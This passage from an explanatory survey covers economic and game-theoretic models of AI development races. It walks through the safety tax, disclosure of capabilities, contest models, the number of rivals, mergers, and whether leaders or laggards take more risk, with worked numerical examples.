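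*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows safety training, but the evidence does not show that the loss is inevitable. Huang and colleagues tested only safety training that comes after reasoning training, and other methods may cause a smaller loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

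Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *SAVeR²* to have eliminated the tax on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They define the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance does not drop. Their method trains a model on safety and reasoning at the same time. Whenever a step that improves safety would make reasoning worse, the method removes the conflicting part of the step. The guarantee that reasoning won't get worse is approximate and holds only for small steps. Removing part of a step also discards some of the safety improvement, so protecting reasoning can slow progress on safety. Sun and colleagues try to limit this by choosing the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety.

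Monitoring a model in use takes computing power and sometimes annoys customers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that block attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help. The filters increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 customer conversations. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused only 0.05 percent of customer queries.

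Benchmarks and computing bills leave out some commercial costs. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, an opinion post, argues that cautious labs may turn down very profitable contracts on safety grounds and so have less revenue and investment. Redwood Research likewise notes that lost usefulness is an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but may account for less than half of what determines feasibility.

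### Safety for customers and safety for everyone else

Some safety work also improves the product. A coding assistant that never deletes the wrong file is safer and sells better, so its developer has a reason to make it reliable even without rules or agreements. But a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons mainly protects people who have never used the product, and ordinary customers notice it only when it blocks a harmless request.

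Most race models describe this second sort of protection. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team benefits from safety only because a disaster would ruin its own payoff too, and no customer pays extra for it. Commercial demand for reliable AI does not refute these models, since a company can build a dependable product and still neglect rare disasters that its customers do not foresee. Jensen and colleagues allow for both possibilities, because τ in their model can be low or even negative when the market rewards safety.

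The same technique can serve both safety and speed. *Notes on risk compensation* cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique makes AI more reliable, but it may also make labs comfortable releasing more capable and possibly more dangerous models. Similarly, Jensen and colleagues note that a carmaker must decide whether its self-driving mode will work only on highways or also in cities. Buyers want the car to be safe either way, but the same level of safety costs more in a city.

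The measurements by Huang and colleagues and by Anthropic deal with refusing harmful requests, which mostly protects outsiders. They do not show what developers would have to give up to prevent a disaster that ruined all of them, which is what θ and τ represent in the models.

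## Does it help to know how far a rival has got?

A developer may want to know how capable a rival is and whether it has stopped. In the founding model, which leaves out luck, public knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that when luck plays a part, this knowledge usually makes a race safer, unless a small lead is worth a great deal. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that learning quickly that a rival has stopped helps firms that trust each other but can wreck an agreement between firms that do not.

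### How much a lead is worth

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the founding model's capabilities, safety levels and scores, but with two states as the players. If the two scores are a and b, the first state wins with probability

exp(ma) / (exp(ma) + exp(mb)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(a − b))),

where exp(x) means the constant 2.718 raised to the power x. This is a *logistic* contest success function, which depends on the difference between the scores and not on their ratio. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62 percent of the time if m is 1 and 99 percent of the time if m is 10. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model turns back into the founding one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same function but writes it with a measure of technological uncertainty, which is 1/m.

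Decisiveness is low when researchers must search through many ideas for one that works, and high when they are refining something that already exists. It can therefore rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer how to build one. The United States raised its spending sharply and later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared it might ignite the atmosphere.

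### Two effects of publishing capabilities

Suppose that two states know they are equally capable, so each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, because m/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at its midpoint. As in the founding model, each race won in this way is worth es, where e is enmity and s is the safety level, and the cost is ε times the chance of winning anyway, which here is ε/2. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

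s = 2/(me), or 1 if 2/(me) is more than 1.

With enmity at 0.9, both states choose a safety level of 0.22 if m is 10 and 0.44 if m is 5. If m is below about 2.2, they take full care, because cutting corners gains them too little.

A state that knows only its own capability cannot react this way to a close race, and cannot relax when it is far ahead. The table compares two pairs of states, with enmity at 0.9, m at 10 and capabilities drawn from between 0 and 1.44. The risks come from solving the model's equations.

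| Capabilities of the two states | Risk if capabilities are private | Risk if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 and 0.72 | 59% | 78% |
| 1.22 and 0.22 | 34% | 9% |

When capabilities are private, a state with a capability of 0.72 chooses a safety level of about 0.41, whoever its rival is. If it learns that its rival is equally capable, it lowers that level to 0.22. A state with a capability of 1.22 chooses about 0.66 when capabilities are private, because its rival might be almost as strong. If it learns that its rival is one point behind, it chooses almost complete safety. Publishing capabilities therefore reduces safety in close races and increases it in unequal ones, and the overall effect depends on which change is larger.

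Whether public or private information is safer depends on decisiveness, m, because decisiveness matters most in a close public race. By the formula, halving m doubles the safety level in such a race. A state that does not know its rival's capability is already unsure how much a small cut in safety would help, so extra luck changes its choice less. As m falls, safety therefore rises faster under public information than under private information, and eventually overtakes it. With the same enmity and range of capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the two carry equal risk at m = 6, with public information riskier above that value and private information riskier below it.

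Averaged over all possible pairs, their equations give roughly these chances of disaster:

| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| No luck at all | 20% | 49% | 49% |

The gap in risk between private and public information is small at these values, and it disappears again when luck plays no part. Decisiveness matters more. Raising it from 5 to 10 adds 13 points to the risk under public information, while publishing capabilities at m = 10 adds five. A government that could choose only one of the two would do better to keep small leads from deciding the race than to control what rivals know about each other's capabilities.

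### Missiles, satellites and a secret bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases, sorted by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap between the rivals was large.

In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, hoping that the United States would give up the competition. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", but he offered no proof. The United States believed it was behind and hurried to build its own. In 1961 it discovered that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The American stock still passed 1,000 by 1965. Most of the build-up therefore came after the United States knew the truth, which casts doubt on the idea that credible disclosure would have prevented it.

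Sputnik and South Africa are the cases on the other side of the argument. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, when the United States was close behind. President Eisenhower then gave his own delayed programme higher priority, and an American satellite followed four months later. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret, built six by 1990 and did not set off a race. The fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states, knowing how far they are behind the nuclear powers, accept peaceful technology instead of racing.

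These four cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they cannot test the model because each was chosen to fill one of its four boxes. South Africa fits its box least well, since neither superpower was competing with it to build a first bomb.

### When the loser's work is dangerous too

So far only the winner could cause a disaster. A state may also run dangerous experiments on the way to losing, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety be a weighted average of the two states' levels:

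γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety),

where γ lies between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 1 the loser's safety has no effect, and at 0.5 it matters as much as the winner's. Risk rises as γ falls, whatever the states know about each other.

If the states know neither their own capability nor each other's, the change multiplies the safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), except that safety cannot exceed 1. With enmity e at 0.9 and γ at 0.5, this factor is 0.55. In the race with m = 10 from the table, the risk rises from 11 to 51 percent. Part of each state's care now protects its rival's victory, which it hardly values, so it takes less care. When states know their own capability, a further problem is that the loser is usually the weaker state and has usually cut more corners to keep up.

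For AI, this means a race is worse if every developer runs dangerous systems internally than if only the first finished product is dangerous. Inspecting only the leader would leave much of the risk in place.

### How far firms go when they can see each other stop

A developer that knows how capable its rival is may still not know whether that rival is about to quit the race. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm decides only when to stop for good, and the danger lasts until both have stopped. The hazard rate depends on how far the most advanced firm has got, and each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

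Suppose first that each firm sees at once when the other stops. Firm B has just stopped, level with firm A. If A also stops, it keeps its current profit for good. If it goes on for a short step ε, its future profits rise by a proportion gε, but with probability λε it loses them all, where λ is the hazard rate. Going on therefore pays only while

g > λ.

The technology goes no further than the point at which g, the proportional gain from advancing alone, first falls to the hazard rate. Beyond that point, a firm that stops can be sure that its rival will stop too, so either firm can end the danger by itself and neither lets the race continue. Before that point, a firm that stops leaves its rival with a reason to carry on and take some of the stopped firm's profit. Fudenberg and Koh describe this upper bound as the choice of a firm that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop.

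The lower bound is where a monopolist would stop. It is again the point at which g falls to the hazard rate, but with g calculated for a firm that advances alone while its rival stays at the start. Fudenberg and Koh assume that facing a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's proportional gain from progress. A firm with a competitor therefore has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist, so the technology always reaches at least the lower bound.

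An illustration with simple numbers shows how wide the range can be. Let two firms with technologies x and y divide a fixed stream of profit, with the first receiving the share

exp(0.4x) / (exp(0.4x) + exp(0.4y)).

The number 0.4 measures how sensitive the shares are to a lead. For this formula, g is 0.4 times the share that the rival still holds. Let the hazard rate be 0.02t when the most advanced technology has reached t. If the firms are level, each has half the profit, so g is 0.2, and the hazard rate reaches that value at t = 10. For the monopolist's bound, the rival stays at zero, and the condition is

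0.4 / (exp(0.4t) + 1) = 0.02t,

which holds at about t = 3.7. The frontier therefore stops somewhere between 3.7 and 10.

The cumulative hazard is 0.01t², so the chance of a disaster along the way rises from about 13 percent if the frontier stops at 3.7 to 63 percent if it stops at 10. Because total profit is fixed in this illustration, the firms take all of this risk only to decide how to divide that profit.

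A firm that stops early on its own loses profit to its rival. If one firm stopped at 5, the other would go on to about 6.7 and earn two thirds of the profit. In every equilibrium of the model, the firms either stop together at the upper bound or stop at different times before reaching it. Knowing exactly when a rival stops therefore prevents endless racing, but firms may still take a very large risk.

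### When a stop takes time to notice

A firm that stops training its most powerful models may be unable to prove it immediately. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped makes no progress while its rival advances, and the danger continues.

In their main example, a firm's own progress makes its profit grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress makes it shrink at a rate β. The hazard rate λ is constant and larger than α, so under perfect monitoring both firms stop immediately. With a discount rate r, stopping first is better than racing forever if the average delay is shorter than

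(λ − α + β) / (rα).

If the delay is longer, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium, but there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. If it is shorter, both firms stop in every equilibrium. Each still prefers the other to stop first, so both may continue past the point at which they should have stopped. As news gets faster, this overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

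Fudenberg and Koh use the values r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If one unit of time is a year, the longest tolerable delay is 15 years. The limit is this long because a disaster would come within a year on average, which makes racing forever almost worthless. If λ were only just above α, the limit would still be five years. In this example, slow monitoring alone is unlikely to prevent restraint between firms that know each other to be rational.

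### When the rival might never stop

The case is harder when a firm fears that its rival will keep racing whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm is either rational or "crazy", meaning that it never stops. A rational rival that thought the danger was negligible could behave the same way. Trust is the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Rational firms can coordinate in two ways. They can both stop on a date that each expects the other to keep, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows once it finds out. A joint date requires less trust when news is slow. With the values above and an average delay of two years, there are three zones:

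- Below about 9 percent trust, neither method works, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, rational firms can stop together on an agreed date, but neither will stop first. Racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- Above about 17 percent, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival seems likely to race on. This limits how often two rational firms can go on forever.

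Faster news moves the boundaries between these zones in opposite directions. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also gives a firm that has agreed to stop on a set date a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Waiting has little downside if the proof comes quickly, and it protects the firm from stopping while a rival that never meant to stop continues. If both firms reason this way, neither stops on the agreed date.

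The next table shows the effect on expected payoff, as a multiple of current yearly profit, for firms with about 8 percent trust. The columns for stopping on the date and for waiting assume that a rational rival keeps to the date, while the last column assumes that it races until it notices the stop. Racing forever is worth 1.18.

| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof on that date | Stop first |
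|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 |

With a delay of four years, stopping on the date is better than waiting for proof, so the agreement can hold. When the delay falls to one year, waiting becomes better and the agreement collapses. Nothing replaces it, because stopping first is still worth less than racing forever. At six months, stopping first is worth slightly more than racing forever, so early stopping becomes possible again. Faster news does only harm when the average delay is between about 2.3 years and about seven months.

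The restraint that returns at six months is weak. Fudenberg and Koh prove only an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms never stop, and with 8 percent trust and a six-month delay, that limit is about 90 percent. At 23 percent trust, it is 8 percent. Firms with less than about 5 percent trust would race in every equilibrium, even if detection were instant.

These thresholds come from an invented example in which racing is nearly suicidal, and a milder danger would require more trust. The conflict between the two ways of stopping does not depend on the exact numbers. It arises because the same news that rewards a firm for going first also lets a firm delay with little loss.

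### What to disclose and what to inspect

The two models suggest different disclosure rules for different kinds of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues favour openness about capabilities while a technology is new and progress depends heavily on luck, but find secrecy safer late in a race between close rivals. They also suggest sharing technology with weak laggards, or paying them, so that they do not race. The missile case also suggests that a claim about capability does little good unless others can check it.

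A regulator would have to judge which stage AI has reached. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that experts still thought human-level AI was decades away, and warned that unfounded hype could make developers take more risk. In their account, states that expect rapid progress probably also believe decisiveness is high. If developers share the much shorter forecast that Amodei gave at Davos, publishing exactly how close they are to one another is more dangerous than it was in 2023, even if that forecast is wrong.

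In an earlier version of the article, Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the model assumes states know what their safety research will achieve. If they do not, cautious states may invest less in it, which makes the race more dangerous. Information about which safety measures work might therefore be worth sharing even when information about capabilities is not. The model also takes what states know as given, so it does not cover a state that spies on its rival or reveals only what suits it.

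The case for inspection is stronger when the aim is to get developers to stop, but a modest improvement can backfire. If developers have little trust in one another and have agreed to stop on the same date, cutting the time inspectors need to confirm a stop from four years to one could destroy the agreement in the example above. Making detection very fast would be safer, as would building trust before relying on inspection. Penalizing developers who wait for proof would also help, since it would remove the gain from waiting.

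An inspection that confirms a developer has stopped can also reveal how far it has got, which is what secrecy protects in a close race. The signal in *Racing to Ruin* avoids this because the rival learns that a firm has stopped but not when. Inspectors could do something similar by certifying that a large training run has ended but not publishing what the resulting model can do. This would not be enough if developers could pause and start again. Fudenberg and Koh's later model covers that situation, and in it hidden internal capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

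Certifying a stop also matters less if existing AI remains dangerous after development stops. *Racing to Ruin* briefly considers this case, in which firms compare their gain from progress with how fast the danger is growing. A severe but steady danger therefore does not stop the race. A higher level of danger can even prolong it, because firms that are likely to lose everything anyway have less to protect.

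## How do the prize and the number of rivals change the race?

How much firms stand to lose depends on the size of the prize and on how many rivals compete for it. In the founding model, the size of the prize doesn't affect the safety levels teams choose. In a disaster, a team loses only what it could have won, so doubling every payoff doubles both the gain and the expected loss from cutting safety. The size of the prize matters when racing costs money, or when a disaster destroys more than the prize.

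### Contests in which everyone pays

Economists use the word *contest* for a competition in which every player pays for its effort and only one wins. In the simplest Tullock contest, each of n rivals wins a prize V with a probability equal to its share of total spending. If one rival spends x and the others spend Y between them, its expected profit is

Vx/(x + Y) − x.

An extra unit of spending raises its chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². The rival keeps spending until that increase, multiplied by V, has fallen to 1, the cost of the unit. If all n rivals spend the same amount, Y is (n − 1)x, and the condition gives

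x = V(n − 1)/n².

For a prize of 100, this gives the following figures.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As more contestants enter, each spends less because its own money has less effect on who wins, but total spending rises. The second contestant adds the most, because a lone contestant has no reason to spend more than a token amount. Adding a second raises the total from almost nothing to 50, while adding a third raises it by only 17.

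Spending rises in proportion to the prize, so two rivals together spend half of it whatever its size. This assumes that each unit of effort costs the same. In the large contests studied in *Success functions in large contests* (2024), where costs rise with the square of effort, contestants spend a larger share of a larger prize.

Rivals also spend more when the contest is more decisive. If the contest success function has an exponent of m, each rival spends m times as much as with an exponent of 1, up to the point where expected profit is zero. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) puts that point at m = n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals. With a prize of 100, each of the two then spends 50, which equals their expected winnings.

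When m is infinite, the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest bid always wins and the losers still pay. A rival that always bid 60 would lose to a bid of 61, so in equilibrium the rivals randomize their bids. Two equal rivals competing for a prize of 100 each choose a bid between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A bid of b then wins with probability b/100, so its expected winnings equal the bid. Each rival spends 50 on average. Five equal rivals would spend 20 each on average, so the expected total is 100 either way. According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*, Posner had claimed that total spending equals the prize. An extra rival raises expected total spending only if luck affects the outcome enough to keep that total below the prize.

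These results apply to research because, as *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) explains, a patent race between patient firms is strategically equivalent to a Tullock contest. If firms invest in turn, total research spending rises with how much they learn about earlier investments, and five to ten firms are enough to bring it close to the value of the prize. Heavy spending becomes dangerous if it takes resources away from safety or hastens an invention that nobody can control.

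### Why weak teams might stay out

Naudé and Dimitri studied the second possibility in *AI & Society* in 2020. Teams in their model choose only how much to invest. Naudé and Dimitri assume that a race is likely to produce an "unfriendly" AGI and ask how governments can influence who takes part.

A team that spends x against a rival's y builds the winning AGI with probability

ax/(b + x + y),

where a is the highest chance its technology allows and b measures how hard the problem is. Because b is above zero, possibly nobody succeeds. Each team maximises its chance of winning, not its profit, and spends as much as it can without expecting a loss. If the prize is V and a unit of effort costs c, a team breaks even when total spending reaches

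ρ = aV/c − b.

Suppose that V is 100, c is 1 and b is 10. A strong team with a = 0.5 has a ρ of 40, and a weaker one with a = 0.4 has a ρ of 30. The strong team spends 40, which gives it a 40 percent chance of success. The weaker team would lose money once spending passed 30, so it stays out. With more teams, only those tied for the highest ρ take part. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that few teams will ever compete for AGI, and point out that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning.

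The conclusion is fragile because it depends on the strong team giving up all profit to drive out its rival. Naudé and Dimitri show that a strong team that wants profit may spend less and let the weaker team enter. In the example, the strong team would then spend 8 and the weaker team 22, making the weaker team more than twice as likely to win as the strong one. Commercial developers presumably care about profit, so the model gives little reason to expect that the field will stay small.

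An intermediate prize also encourages investment. Suppose a team could instead build a useful but not dominant AI worth 20, with a maximum probability of 50 percent. This raises the strong team's ρ from 40 to 50 and its chance of building AGI from 40 to about 42 percent. Naudé and Dimitri say that such a prize makes public control more urgent, yet they also recommend that governments offer one. They expect that fewer teams could afford the higher investment, and they want governments to pay the prize through public procurement, with contracts that require safeguards and coordinate the work. Most of the benefit would have to come from the safeguards, since the money alone makes AGI more likely.

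Naudé and Dimitri also propose taxing the winner, at a higher rate the less friendly its AGI is. A 50 percent tax would cut the strong team's spending from 40 to 15, and at 80 percent nobody would enter. Sharing the winner's profits, the subject of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, also makes winning less valuable. A government cannot collect the tax after a disaster that ruins everyone, so the tax works only if developers expect officials to judge friendliness correctly in advance. Naudé and Dimitri add that countries would eventually have to coordinate their taxes, because companies can move profits abroad.

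### Splitting a fixed pool between speed and safety

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms again choose how safe to be, dividing limited resources between speed and safety. *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) summarised an earlier version of the model for a seminar. The time each firm needs to finish is partly random. The risk of catastrophe depends on the ratio of speed to safety at the firm that finishes first. If a catastrophe occurs, every firm suffers a large loss. Otherwise, the winner takes the prize.

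If more firms divide the same pool of resources, each has a smaller share and less influence over who wins, so each becomes slower. But, as in the founding model, a firm's own carelessness hurts it less when it has more rivals, because it finishes first less often. Each firm therefore cuts safety by a larger proportion than speed. The industry as a whole moves faster, and the AI that arrives is more dangerous.

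A small example with invented formulas and numbers reproduces this pattern. The prize V and the loss L from a disaster are both 100. A firm that devotes a share p of its resources to speed has a probability p of causing a disaster if it finishes first. The industry would take one year on average to build AGI if it devoted all its resources to speed, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year.

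| Firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Average wait for AGI | Expected value of AGI to each firm on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 6.9 years | 71 |
| 2 | 22% | 4.5 years | 17 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 3.7 years | −13 |
| 10 | 29% | 3.4 years | −22 |

The last column is (1 − p)V/n − pL, because each firm has one chance in n of the prize but bears the whole loss. It reaches zero at three firms, this example's *critical market size*. With more than three firms, every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but all of them still race.

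A firm would lose even more by leaving the race. With five firms, and accounting for the wait, each firm's expected loss is about 9 if it stays and about 19 if it leaves, because the other four would carry on and it would have no chance of the prize. Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's separate model also describes rivals who race for a prize of negative expected value. Gan regards the basic tradeoff between speed and safety as familiar and concentrates on measuring its size.

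### Why extra resources can help or harm

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the market is smaller than the critical size, but more dangerous if the market is larger.

The example shows why. Let U be what a firm expects to gain from the rest of the race while nobody has finished. A little extra speed makes the firm more likely to finish now, but finishing ends the race, and U with it. In equilibrium, the net value of the extra speed equals what the firm gives up:

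V − 2p(V + L) = U.

The 2 is there because extra speed adds a chance of finishing dangerously and also makes the firm's AI more dangerous whenever it finishes.

In the equation, a firm with a high U chooses a low p. A firm with good prospects has less reason to gamble on finishing now, while one with bad prospects has more reason to finish before a rival does. Extra resources at every firm bring AGI closer, and firms give more weight to nearer events, so good prospects improve and bad ones get worse. At the critical size, U is zero, so resources have no effect on risk.

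In the next table, a firm with few resources would need ten years on average to finish alone if it spent everything on speed. A firm with ten times the resources would need one year.

| Firms | Risk with few resources each | Risk with ten times as much each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% |
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | 28% |
| 10 | 29% | 31% |

A cap on computing power would therefore make the resulting AI safer in a crowded race but more dangerous in a race between two firms, although it would delay AGI in both. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both speed and safety. Supporting competitors before limiting their number would put more resources into a crowded race.

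A regulator would struggle to tell whether an industry is above or below the critical size. In the example, the critical size is 2 + V/L, where V is the value of the prize and L is the loss from a disaster. It is three firms if the prize and the loss are equally large, but six if the prize is worth four times the loss. An industry of five firms could be above or below the critical size, depending on how the firms' leaders value the prize and the loss.

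### When two rivals are the worst number

A year before his paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, Polborn published a model with almost the opposite result. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), every rival completes its AI and competes with it, so any of them can cause the catastrophe. Each chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive, but if anyone loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers. The rival with the loosest restrictions sets the risk for all, so a stricter rival reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the rivals therefore choose equally loose restrictions, even if some value victory much less than others.

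Let a catastrophe cost each rival 1, let winning be worth π, and let α be the decisiveness of the contest, in which looseness counts as performance. If the risk rises in proportion to looseness, a small further loosening stops paying when the odds of catastrophe reach

απ(n − 1)/[n(n + π)].

If π is 0.1 and α is 30, the odds of catastrophe with two rivals are about 0.71, or a 42 percent chance, even though each rival considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. With five rivals, the formula gives 32 percent. That figure is too low because the formula accounts only for small changes, and at 32 percent a rival would gain by loosening its restrictions by a tenth all at once. The lowest risk at which no rival gains from any change is about 38 percent, which is still lower than the risk with two rivals.

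Extra rivals reduce the risk here because slightly loosening safety standards is less likely to put a developer ahead of all of them, while a catastrophe remains just as bad for that developer however many others die ("Dead is dead", as Polborn puts it). In the 2026 model, a firm's own carelessness harms it only if it finishes first. The two models' results differ largely because they make different assumptions about whether a developer that loses the race can still cause a disaster.

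Polborn's result also depends on all rivals facing the same unknown threshold, so that an extra developer adds no separate source of accidents. If each developer could fail in its own way, more developers would mean more chances of failure. The figures above also assume that rivals settle on the safest equilibrium, but there is always another in which everyone is as reckless as possible.

### Would merging developers make AI safer?

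Both models are safest with a single developer. Merging five developers into two lowers the risk in the 2026 model but raises it in Polborn's. Armstrong and colleagues also favoured mergers in most cases.

Most of the gain comes from the last merger. In the example with a fixed pool, going from five firms to two lowers the risk from 27 to 22 percent, and going to one lowers it to 14 percent. But the last merger also concentrates the most power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a warning that a company with a decisive lead could turn economic dominance into political control, even "a world government dictatorship". The contest models do not include this danger. If such a dictatorship would be as bad as a disaster, merging all five firms would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of dictatorship by less than about 13 percentage points.

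Less competition could also weaken some safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest in preventing many kinds of accident, though not rare catastrophes. A monopolist would have less reason to fear losing customers after an ordinary failure.

Mergers may reduce the number of rivals only temporarily, because they make entry more attractive. In the Tullock contest for a prize of 100, merging five rivals into two raises each one's expected profit from 4 to 25. If entry costs 10, a third firm would expect to earn 11 from the contest and would enter, while a fourth would expect only 6 and would stay out. In an AI race, even an expected loss may not keep newcomers out, just as it does not make existing firms leave. A government that wanted to keep the number of rivals low would need to control entry, for instance through licences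 or access to computing power, which would protect the remaining firms from new competition.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do find a case for one kind of entrant, a cautious public developer. In the example with two private firms, suppose a government adds a perfectly safe project that would take ten years on average to finish alone. The total risk falls from 22 to 16 percent, because the public project wins about three races in ten. The private firms become slightly less careful, since they have less chance of the prize. With five private firms, they become slightly more careful, because a safe rival improves their poor prospects. These gains would shrink if the public project cut safety when it fell behind.

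## Who takes more risk, the leader or the laggard?

In the founding model, a careless laggard is harmless because it always loses. If luck affects the outcome, the laggard can win, or cause a disaster while trying. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when a state that has fallen behind will take this gamble. The full draft dates from November 2022 and is labelled "preliminary". Fudenberg and Koh still cited that version in September 2026.

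### Waiting, deploying carefully and gambling

Two states compete to be first to deploy a technology that brings a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. In every period, each state decides whether to wait or deploy.

At level 1, a state can deploy only a weak version of the technology, which is risky because the state barely understands it. At level 2, it can deploy a stronger version that is equally risky, or the weak version, which it now understands well enough to use more safely. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can win without any risk. After each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

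An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. If both states deploy, the one with the stronger version goes first, and a coin toss settles ties. The other state gets its turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. If both attempts fail harmlessly, the race continues.

Each state gets 0 for victory, −e for defeat and −1 for a disaster. These are the founding model's payoffs lowered by 1, with e again standing for enmity. Since e lies between 0 and 1, a disaster is always worse than defeat. Where the model has several equilibria, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe use the one with the least risk, so real rivals could take more risk than their results suggest.

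### The enmity at which a laggard gambles

Suppose that a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys, it wins with probability p and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise the attempt fizzles and it loses anyway. Compared with waiting, deploying gains it e with probability p and costs it a further 1 − e with probability d. It gambles if pe is greater than d(1 − e), which means that

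e > d/(p + d).

If p and d are both 10 percent, the laggard gambles when enmity is above 0.5. If its chance of winning is only 2 percent, enmity has to be above 0.83. A laggard with no chance of winning never gambles, however high its enmity.

In the full model, defeat is not certain, because a laggard that waits might still catch up. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Each state has a 5 percent chance per period of moving up a level, and its attempts have these results:

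| State and version deployed | Wins | Disaster | Fizzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, weak version | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Level 2, weak version | 19% | 1% | 80% |
| Level 2, strong version | 20% | 10% | 70% |

Solving the model for a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1 gives the risk of disaster over the whole race. The last column shows the risk if the laggard has caught up to level 2.

| Enmity | Leader | Laggard | Risk with a gap | Risk when level |
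|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | Waits | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 to 0.13 | Waits | Waits | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| 0.13 to 0.52 | Deploys weak version | Waits | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Above 0.52 | Deploys weak version | Gambles | 23.7% | 4.3% |

The chance of catching up raises the laggard's enmity threshold only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.52. Above that threshold, a gap is far more dangerous than a close race, because a laggard that catches up can deploy the same weak version with a tenth of the risk. Below it, the laggard waits while it is behind, and catching up gives it a reason to start deploying. This doubles the risk in the second row but hardly changes it in the third.

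*Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches the same conclusion more generally. A laggard waits if enmity is moderate or its technology is too weak, but cuts corners if it is both highly hostile and capable. Numerical examples in the 2022 draft show a similar pattern when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, when even level 3 carries some risk, and when three states compete. With three states, two leaders and one laggard can be the safest combination at intermediate values.

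The result depends on the model's assumption that a state that learns to build a stronger version also learns to use the weaker one safely. A laggard that stole a rival's finished system might gain its power without that understanding, and would then have less reason to become careful. The one-shot model by Emery-Xu and colleagues doesn't include such learning, and in it a close race leads both sides to cut safety.

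### Why the leader may deploy early as well

The leader's best choice also depends on whether the laggard gambles. Suppose enmity is 0.6 and the leader expects to master the technology at the end of the current period. If the laggard waits, the leader should wait too, since it will soon win without risk and an early attempt would add a 1 percent chance of disaster.

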